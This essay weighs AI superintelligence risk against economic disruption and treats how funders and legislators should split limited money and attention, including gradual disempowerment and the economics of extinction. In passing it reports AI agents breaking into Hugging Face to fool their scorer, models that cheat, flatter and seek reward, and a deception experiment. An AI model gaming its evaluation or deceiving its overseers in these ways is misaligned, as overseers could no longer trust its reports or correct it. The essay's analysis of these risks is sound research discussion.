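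Proponents of putting the economic problem first identify a real conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might prevent an uncontrollable system from spreading, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. However, their view that only work on superintelligence risk gets in the way of the other problem doesn't fit their premise that attention is finite. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year and passes one on retraining, it won't pass one on inspecting training runs.

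### Forecasts too uncertain to plan on

Müller and Spielkamp accuse forecasters of false precision. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe comes from asking people for their opinions, whereas we can estimate the chance of heads by tossing a coin many times. Putting both numbers into the same formula makes the forecast look more reliable than it is. They also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because that presents a choice as a fact everyone else must adapt to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal while remaining ordinary technologies.

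The objection to false precision is a good reason to distrust any plan that would change completely if 5% became 2%, but not a reason to ignore the risk. Price notes that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that when a decision can't wait, doing nothing is just one of the options. Deciding to spend nothing on superintelligence risk also relies on a forecast that the risk is small or that there will be time to deal with it later.

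Long-run economic forecasts are also uncertain. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were very unsure how many Americans would be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Someone who refuses to plan around uncertain forecasts would also have to stop planning for mass unemployment and work only on the harm visible now.

Müller and Spielkamp are right that nobody has to accept superintelligence as inevitable, but this doesn't make the economic problem more urgent. People who fear superintelligence can also treat it as a choice. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

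### A sceptical paper and the events of 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the most detailed case that evidence for superintelligence risk is missing. He separates observable risks, such as job displacement, biased algorithms and the concentration of power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself. He argues that the catastrophe theory requires sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness and lethal misalignment, and that none of these has appeared in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an "intelligence explosion". The paper is dated 30 November 2025, so his argument can be tested against the following year's evidence.

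The claim about strategic awareness has held up worst. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as part of an effort to fool their automated scorer. El Louadi doesn't define strategic awareness precisely, so he could reply that the agents were only pursuing the task OpenAI had set them. But planning around one's overseers is the part of strategic awareness that matters most for safety.

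His claim about lethal misalignment still stands. Rogoff notes that the Hugging Face breach caused no serious harm. AI hasn't sustained its own improvement without people either, although the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* take automated AI research seriously enough to want tools for slowing it.

El Louadi also argues that progress is becoming more expensive. Yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. METR's estimate of the longest software task that AI can complete reliably has no such limit, and it roughly doubled in the spring of 2026.

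His argument about flattery is also questionable. He says that a model that tells users what they want to hear is too deferential to fit the theory of power-seeking. But pleasing one party can give a model a reason to deceive another, as in the broken-promise experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

El Louadi says that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of the theory. How much more depends on how likely an explosion was during those years if the theory is right. Suppose someone gives the theory a 10% chance of being right. If they thought it implied a 50% chance of an explosion by 2025, the lack of one should lower their estimate to about 5%. If they thought it implied only a 5% chance, because earlier systems were too weak to do AI research, their estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. Most of those 60 years are weak evidence about the systems of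 2026.

The observable level also includes a forecast. El Louadi supports the labour entry with a figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is not a count of jobs lost.

### Acemoglu on "distorted intelligence"

Acemoglu's view has changed with the technology. In 2021 he wrote that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. In August 2026 he told Fortune that only someone with their head in the sand could still think AI merely parrots its training data. He now argues that the problem is how companies train it.

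Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* attributes the 2026 break-ins to "distorted intelligence". It argues that models learn to cheat and flatter because companies reward them for imperfect measures such as user approval, finished tasks and test scores. It compares these models to cars with powerful engines but faulty steering and brakes. It proposes using measures that are harder to game and confining models to well-defined areas such as legal work.

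The economist Joshua Gans replies that the systems may be both highly capable and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have traditionally feared (Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine pursues a badly chosen goal, making paperclips, with great skill. Gans doesn't conclude that safety should come first. He worries that confining AI to safe areas would stop people from experimenting with it, and he is optimistic that society can correct problems as they arise.

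Acemoglu's diagnosis is close to goal misspecification. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". But alignment researchers are still trying to develop better training and monitoring, so his reassurance depends on their success. He calls preventing rogue superintelligence a "more urgent" challenge than the broader question of whose interests AI serves, though he says both matter. Acemoglu remains the best-known advocate of attention to workers, but by late 2026 he was no longer telling people to stop worrying about rogue superintelligence.

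### Does talk of extinction distract people?

These arguments matter more if the two problems compete. Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention from present harms, and some add that this suits technology companies. El Louadi calls the warnings an ideological distraction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

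Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public in three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They all then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

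The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

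*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.*

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction from those harms was the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not appear in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

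Participants also rated existential and immediate harms as having about the same impact. Most people would say on reflection that human extinction is worse than misinformation, so the ratings are a poor guide to how bad people think each problem is.

A second study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them likely to act, for example by signing a petition. It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest on average and existential risk scored lowest. The researchers describe children as a close second.

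If issues compete for public attention, warnings about extinction seem to be losing. But three messages cover little of what could be said about a theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician, and in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with political action.

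Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want stronger regulation of AI, including its catastrophic risks. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect public pressure on those subjects to produce rules that also reduce the larger risks, including extinction.

### Concern is plentiful, but time and money are limited

Neither study can show whether the two problems compete for resources. A person can rate both at nine out of ten, but the time that senators and researchers spend on one problem, and the money that foundations give to it, aren't available for the other. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of news coverage or a campaign aimed at legislators.

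Events in 2023 give some evidence on whether warnings about extinction draw limited attention and money away from AI's present harms. That spring, prominent researchers and company leaders signed public warnings about advanced AI, including one about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI in October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, whereas its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to extinction.

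This makes a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms unlikely, but ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, which could hide a smaller effect. If a foundation's AI budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million while the share for present harms falls from 50% to 30%, spending on present harms still rises from $5 million to $6 million. Without the warnings, the share might have stayed at 50% and spending might have reached $10 million. The grants and searches also mostly concern bias and ethics, so they are weak evidence about research on jobs.

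A better test would measure something in fixed supply, such as legislators' time. In September 2026, after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the race between companies, Infobae reported that Senator Ted Cruz called AI a catastrophic risk and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for safeguards and a testing regime. Researchers could count the days Senate committees spent on AI and employment before and after that month, and compare the change with that in legislatures where the warning received less coverage. If the days spent on employment fell only where the warning was prominent, critics would have much better evidence of distraction than they have from any survey.

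## The case for putting superintelligence risk first

A Senate committee with time for one set of hearings, or a foundation with money for one more grant, has to choose between the two problems. The usual reasons for choosing superintelligence risk are that far more is at stake, nobody could undo the harm, and the research may have to be finished before the danger arrives.

### How much is at stake

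The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing everybody would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates the value of reducing extinction risk. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10 million billion (10¹⁶) people could still be born. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or 100 million.

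This calculation depends on valuing people who don't exist yet. Some philosophers see no moral reason to create happy people, and others reject any plan that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Thorstad sets both objections aside and disputes the arithmetic in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Humanity has to survive ten million centuries to live out the billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so requires a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who share Bostrom's concern put this century's risk at 15–20%. People alive today also have little influence over the risk a million years from now.

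Risks in later centuries also reduce the value of surviving this one. In a model on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a cut in this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*, where *f* is the fraction of the risk removed, *v* is the value of the present century, and *r* is the risk in every century. The model values the second century at 2*v*, the third at 3*v*, and so on. If *r* is 1%, removing all of this century's risk is worth 100 times the present century. If *r* is 20%, it is worth only five times the present century, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. People who think the future is very dangerous therefore have less reason to expect astronomical gains from reducing this century's risk, unless they also think the danger will pass. Some do think so, and an aligned superintelligence might end the danger, but that claim needs its own evidence.

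The argument from scale does not depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases he models, even if future generations are given no weight.

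However, a large risk justifies spending only if the spending reduces it. If $1 billion of research lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, it would save eight million expected lives at $125 each, far less than the roughly $5,000 that Thorstad cites as the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each life would cost $12,500. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth, and some safety research might even raise the risk by helping companies sell powerful models sooner. The same billion dollars would put about 35,000 young people through Year Up, a programme whose benefits researchers have measured in a trial. The scale of the risk is therefore a strong reason to look for research that would reduce it, but a weak reason to fund any particular project.

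### Harm that nobody can undo

The United States created unemployment insurance in 1935, six years after the crash that began the Great Depression. That was too late for many people, but the program has helped later generations. Human extinction would leave no later generations to help. Bostrom points out that humanity has no record of surviving dangers from technologies it hasn't yet built.

Some economic and political harm might also be permanent. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues that AI could gradually erode liberal democracy even if it works exactly as intended, because it amplifies the existing concentration of capital. Bostrom's own definition of an existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also a future in which humanity masters advanced technology and gets permanently stuck with a terrible society. A world where a few owners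 of AI ruled everybody else forever might fit this definition.

This objection is serious, but it applies to an extreme form of economic disruption. Past tyrannies have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could desert, strike or rebel. Machines that could do all of these people's work might remove that dependence, but a shortage of entry-level jobs doesn't.

### Research that can't wait

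Suppose that a severe jobs crisis and a system capable of escaping human control will both arrive in eight years, and that learning to align such a system takes ten. Alignment researchers would have needed to start two years ago. But a government unprepared for the jobs crisis could still begin sending people money within weeks, as the United States did during the 2020 pandemic.

But research done too early may not apply to the systems that are eventually built. The alignment researchers at Asilomar in 2017 could not have run the experiments on reward-seeking described earlier, because the language models used in those experiments did not yet exist. If the first superintelligent system works differently from today's models, some current research will be of little use. Waiting until that system's design is known would avoid this waste, but it might leave only months for the work. A sensible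 compromise is to favour methods that researchers can retest on each new generation of models.

Economic policy can also need a long lead time. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments should decide who will share ownership of AI systems before those systems replace large amounts of human work. A treasury can send payments quickly, but only if it can still tax the companies that have the money. Lead time is therefore a strong reason not to postpone alignment research until after a jobs crisis, but a weaker argument against doing long-term economic research now.

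### Which would come first?

In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Karnofsky doubts that mass unemployment will arrive before dangerous AI, as people who would start with the economic problem often assume. If AI replaced more than three million American truck drivers, most would find other work, as displaced workers generally have during centuries of automation. They would be permanently out of work only if machines outperformed them at nearly everything anyone would pay for, including caring for people, intricate manual jobs and interviewing neighbours for surveys.

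Karnofsky thinks this would take AI and robots able to do everything that, say, 10% of people can do. AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers might need fewer abilities, since it could manage without nimble hands or a comforting manner. It might come first, and by speeding up technology it could bring the risk of extinction. Karnofsky suspects that people who expect decades between the two are assuming that the same things are difficult for machines and humans.

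Events in 2026 fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem while total employment at the firms in the ADP study was still higher than before ChatGPT. This is only partial evidence, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had likewise judged in 2025 that mass unemployment would require considerably better models than those available then, but that large-scale phishing would not (*machines of ruthless efficiency*).

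Karnofsky's case is weakest on temporary displacement, which he sets aside as nothing importantly new. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that workers could be much worse off even if everyone had a job, because wages could fall, firms could stop training beginners, or owners could keep most of the gains. When manufacturing moved to China, world output grew and consumers benefited, but many industrial towns in the American Midwest went into long decline.

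Temporary changes can also do lasting damage. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then moving to more valuable work. Hospitals would need human doctors again, but medical schools would have withered by then.

Karnofsky's argument therefore counts against the claim that permanent mass unemployment must come first. Milder disruption may already have begun, which is a reason to help displaced workers now. But nobody knows whether the end of paid work or loss of control would come first, so this milder disruption doesn't justify preparing for the end of paid work first.

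### Are unemployment and extinction the same event?

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026), who led the AI Impacts survey, questions whether the two problems are separate. She starts by summarizing the argument for extinction risk, which is that people will build AI that does everything better than they can, turn it into independent agents, and fail to give those agents the right goals. Such agents might kill everyone, but they could also achieve their goals in ways people already do, such as earning money, investing it, forming alliances and winning political arguments.

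Grace thinks that if people lost only their wages, the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. But machines good enough to make people unemployable would probably also beat them at investing, persuasion and politics. People would then have no ordinary way to get what they need, unless the machines cared about them. Grace compares choosing between the two worries to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

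Grace allows that either disaster could happen alone. The table sets out the possibilities.

| | AI does what its owners want | AI pursues goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| People still do much of the work | Some workers lose jobs or pay | A very capable system could seize control while most people still have jobs |
| Machines do nearly all the work | Owners and governments decide how everyone else lives | People lose their incomes and their control together |

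Some readers replied that even total unemployment would not by itself kill everyone. If one person owned every machine, that person's family would still have food, and a government that kept its authority could tax the owner to feed everybody else. If the machines stopped obeying their owners, the deaths would result from that disobedience rather than from unemployment. Readers also pointed out that a public backlash or a failed takeover could stop AI development after many people had lost their jobs but before anyone lost control of it.

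These objections show that the two problems have different causes even when they arrive together. In a companion post, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace similarly distinguishes a flood of cheap mental work from the arrival of new agents. Cheap mental work could cause unemployment even if humans controlled AI perfectly, but extinction by the route Grace describes also requires agents with the wrong goals.

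### Comparative advantage

Another objection is that people might never become unemployable, because everyone has a *comparative advantage* in something, even if a machine is better at every task. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would.

Smith gives the example of an hour-long medical appointment, which is worth $1,000 if AI provides it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of engineering work instead, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job despite being only a fifth as productive.

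This depends on computing power being scarce. If the computing power for an appointment cost only $10, a patient could buy $200 worth of AI advice for $2, and the human doctor couldn't charge more than $2 for the same benefit. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society so rich that people would keep finding more valuable uses for computing power, which would keep its price up.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts that people gain from trade under the principle of comparative advantage, but argues that their wages could still be too low to buy enough food. If companies can add AI workers faster than factories, roads and land, each extra worker produces less, which pushes down human wages. Faster innovation could offset this for years, but probably not forever. The essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years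 and two in three within a century, though these are one person's guesses. Even if wages fell that far, people could still live well on payments from the state or income from property.

Smith worries that AI will outbid people for energy and land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but city land had become too valuable for stables. Smith therefore favours laws limiting how much energy and land data centres can use.

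Comparative advantage also assumes that the stronger party trades. A system that could take a farm would not need to hire the farmer or pay for the land. The principle may therefore be a reason to worry less about jobs if machines respect property, but it is not evidence that they will.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control even if no AI system rebelled or tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending equals about 70% of it, so firms mostly serve customers who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and take some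 notice of what they want.

The process could begin with ordinary business decisions. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers and investments because its rivals are growing faster that way. Students stop training for work that machines will soon do, which leaves firms with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of wages. In some oil-rich states, the government can already ignore citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Automated police and armies would remove another restraint, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the government does.

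In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't get even basic necessities, because machines outbid them for land and energy or the economy stops supplying what humans need. Redistribution could prevent poverty, but it would make people depend on a state that no longer needed them.

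Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the forces that would speed up the process but not those that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists. The open letter from AI company employees and the congressional bill to ban superintelligence are early signs of such a reaction.

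Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies that profit from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Jedlička makes a good case that the path would be less smooth than they suggest, but doesn't show that people would win. A strike pressures an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would have to come early.

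The argument is still theoretical, though researchers could test parts of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labour to receive 50% of US output in 2050, which would still leave firms and governments heavily dependent on workers. If labour's share fell much faster than that, gradual disempowerment would become a more urgent concern.

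### Shared causes, different remedies

At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Many people mocked Blumenthal's suggestion. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the critique of the labels "near-term" and "long-term", thinks the two threats may be more closely related than they sound (*Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*).

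Whittlestone argues that preserving people's power as well as their income calls for different remedies than preserving income alone. A basic income replaces wages but not the influence that comes from doing necessary work. Governments might instead reserve some jobs for people, in areas such as politics or infrastructure, so that humanity keeps control of them. Whittlestone considers this question highly neglected, despite the general discussion of AI and jobs.

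Both extreme outcomes become possible when AI can do nearly everything people can, so slowing its development toward that point could reduce both risks. Most other remedies help with only one. For example, wage insurance won't stop a misaligned system, and even a perfectly obedient system can put its owner's employees out of work. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), most of the work of managing gradual loss of control comes after AI has been developed, in how society adopts it and meets people's economic needs. Alignment researchers mostly intervene earlier, during training.

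If machines come to do nearly all work, alignment arguably comes first, because a government can't redistribute the output of machines that neither it nor their owners control. Successful alignment would leave people in charge of the machines and able to argue about who gets what, though it wouldn't guarantee a fair distribution. If AI continues to do only part of the work, this reason is much weaker, and help for displaced workers could easily do more good. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely near-complete automation is and how soon it would happen.

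The remedies also depend on different people, mainly AI companies for superintelligence risk and legislatures for economic disruption. An expert on unemployment insurance can't quickly move into interpretability research, and few machine-learning researchers know how to design a benefit system. Putting superintelligence risk first would therefore change little of most established specialists' work. It would mainly affect students choosing a field, legislators deciding what to discuss, and funders with uncommitted money.

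## How a fixed budget would be divided

A funder needs to know where the next dollar would do more good, which may not be on the worse problem. A city that loses far more to fires than to floods each year might still gain more by spending its next million dollars on flood barriers, because it already has a fire station in every district.

Foundations often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. The three factors should be multiplied. Some people instead score each one out of ten and add up the scores, which would give a fairly high total to a terrible problem that nobody can do anything about.

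### A simple model

Suppose that research on a problem produces a benefit of

benefit = *V* · *k* · ln(*S*)

*V* is the stakes, *k* is the tractability, *S* is total spending on the problem, and ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of the curve:

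marginal value = *V* · *k* / *S*

The marginal value of spending on a problem is its importance (*V*) times its tractability (*k*) times its neglectedness (1/*S*, where *S* is the amount spent on it). A funder gets the most from a fixed budget by moving money towards the problem with the higher marginal value until the two values are equal. Spending on each problem is then proportional to its *V* · *k*.

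This example uses invented numbers. If superintelligence risk has 100 times the stakes of economic disruption and one-twentieth the tractability, its *V* · *k* is five times larger, so the best split is 5 to 1 in its favor. If people already spend $10 million on superintelligence risk for every $1 million on economic disruption, the marginal values are in the ratio 5/10 to 1/1, so the next dollar does twice as much good on economic disruption, despite its smaller stakes. If the spending ratio is 2 to 1, the next dollar does two and a half times as much good on superintelligence risk.

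Nobody knows the real values of *V* and *k*. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence risk is 2,000 times less tractable, rather than 20 times, would get a best split of 1 to 20. The model is still useful for locating disagreements, since two funders may agree about the stakes and differ only about whether alignment research works.

### When the logarithm is a bad assumption

One reason to expect logarithmic returns is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, and each tenfold range is equally likely. There are four such ranges, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Another $1 million adds about one point once funders have spent $10 million, but only about a hundredth of a point once they have spent $1 billion.

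Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that whole fields also have roughly logarithmic returns, because researchers tend to make the easiest and most valuable discoveries first. He cites drug development in the United States, where the number of newly approved drugs has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources spent on finding them have grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, though he acknowledges it may have other causes. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law from counts of first-rate scientific discoveries.

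The law is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. With square-root returns, quadrupling the money doubles the benefit, and the best split is in proportion to the square of *V* · *k*. In the invented example, that split is 25 to 1. With spending at 10 to 1, the next dollar would then do about 1.6 times as much good on superintelligence risk as on economic disruption, which reverses the earlier result even though the funder's view of the stakes and tractability hasn't changed.

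Some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. Economists learn very little from a retraining trial that is too small to detect a realistic effect, so the money that makes it large enough is worth more than the money before it. Other spending has almost no diminishing returns. Giving $1,000 a month to twice as many unemployed people costs twice as much and helps about twice as many. The model therefore suits research on income support better than income support itself, which would take most of the money for displaced workers. The model also can't describe safety research that ends up raising the risk.

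### Cheap discoveries or dead ends

A field's maturity affects two parts of the formula in opposite directions. A mature field has usually had more money, so *S* is high and the best ideas may already have been pursued. But it also has data, trained people and methods that others trust, which raise *k*. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, for example, could study wage insurance using existing records, without running a trial.

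An immature field may offer cheap first discoveries, such as the test for reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues devised, which other teams can reuse on each new model. Or the field may have no workable approach, in which case a lack of funding doesn't mean it is neglected. Hardly anyone funds research on perpetual-motion machines, for example, because they can't work.

Current alignment methods may or may not extend to systems far more capable than people. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that they will, in which case *k* is 0.04, and a 75% chance that they won't, in which case *k* is zero. The average, 0.01, is the right value for the formula if the stakes are the same in both cases. But the first grants also provide information. If $20 million of experiments showed that a method fails whenever a model becomes more capable than its overseer, funders could spend the rest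 of the money on something else. This is a reason to favour projects that could soon show clearly that a method fails, and to value early grants more highly than the average suggests.

Economic disruption doesn't have a single *k* either. Research on helping workers after a moderate shock is fairly mature, but nobody has tested a remedy for near-complete automation. A grant to study cash payments in an economy with hardly any jobs could be as speculative as a grant for alignment, so a funder should estimate *k* for each project rather than for economic disruption as a whole.

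### What economists would pay to avoid extinction

Some economists have tried to estimate how much a society should spend to reduce extinction risk from AI. Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones doubts this was the ideal amount.

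That would be the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, but real spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's main case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening, once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Only people alive today count. The table shows the best level of spending in his model and how it changes with the assumptions.

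| Assumption | Share of GDP each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| Main case (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

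These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8% of GDP per head for ten years, or about $134,000, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare ten years of risk reduction with only one year of cost. If all ten years of cost are included and the other assumptions stay the same, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%, or 0.8% for people who also value a future generation.

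This weakens Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and makes the probability of catastrophe matter even more. The LEAP experts' median estimates of that probability for 2050 are 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress, on either side of the 2.4% threshold, though they include disasters short of extinction. Jones's simpler argument still holds. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth a great deal of money, if anyone can find a way to spend it that works.

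*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that transformative AI is safe. In one of its main cases, AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, people discount future well-being by 3% a year, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same formula gives about 19% for a 1% chance and 2% for a 0.1% chance.

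The 87.5% figure is so high partly because the economy would grow so fast. At 30% a year, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be back at today's standard of living within eight years. The figure is the most they would pay for complete safety, which no research programme can guarantee, so it isn't an estimate of how much to spend on alignment.

Growiec and Prettner's results depend heavily on how much extra wealth improves people's lives. In the case just described, people would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth, rather than go without transformative AI. If well-being levels off faster as people get richer, they would accept only about one chance in 100,000. But the published numbers behind this second figure imply an extreme assumption, that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value.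 They would then already have nearly all the well-being that money can buy. If they consumed only 47 times that amount, the acceptable risk would rise to about 1.2%.

A higher probability of catastrophe raises the value of safety in both models. It tends to lower that value if similar dangers return every century, as in the Practical Ethics model. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that this holds across a range of assumptions.

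In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) objects that estimates like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Thompson argues that even a selfish one would hold back from the worst harms unless people couldn't punish it, they couldn't flee to a rival system, and it cared little about the future. A patient ruler takes only part of what its subjects produce, because ruined subjects produce nothing next year. This argument assumes that human output is worth the land and energy people use. If machines could produce more with that land and energy, even a patient superintelligence would gain by taking them.

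These estimates compare safety spending with ordinary consumption, not with help for workers, so none of them shows how to divide money between the two problems. Some of that help doesn't compete with safety research for money. For example, a government could expand wage insurance without cutting other spending, because it paid for itself in the US study.

### Early work and late work

The value of a grant also depends on when the work happens. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described a problem he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help, so early research may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that a year of specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

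Other kinds of work are more valuable if they come early. Changing a field's direction helps more before people have gone far in the wrong one. Training benefits the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Research that requires a long series of steps also needs an early start, because adding more people at the end can't replace the missing years. Ord was least sure about this last point.

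In 2014, surveys of AI experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. By March 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI, given in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason to delay specific research than it was in 2014. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so slow work such as founding a research field or training students could still prove useful. He recommends planning for the whole range of dates instead of relying on one.

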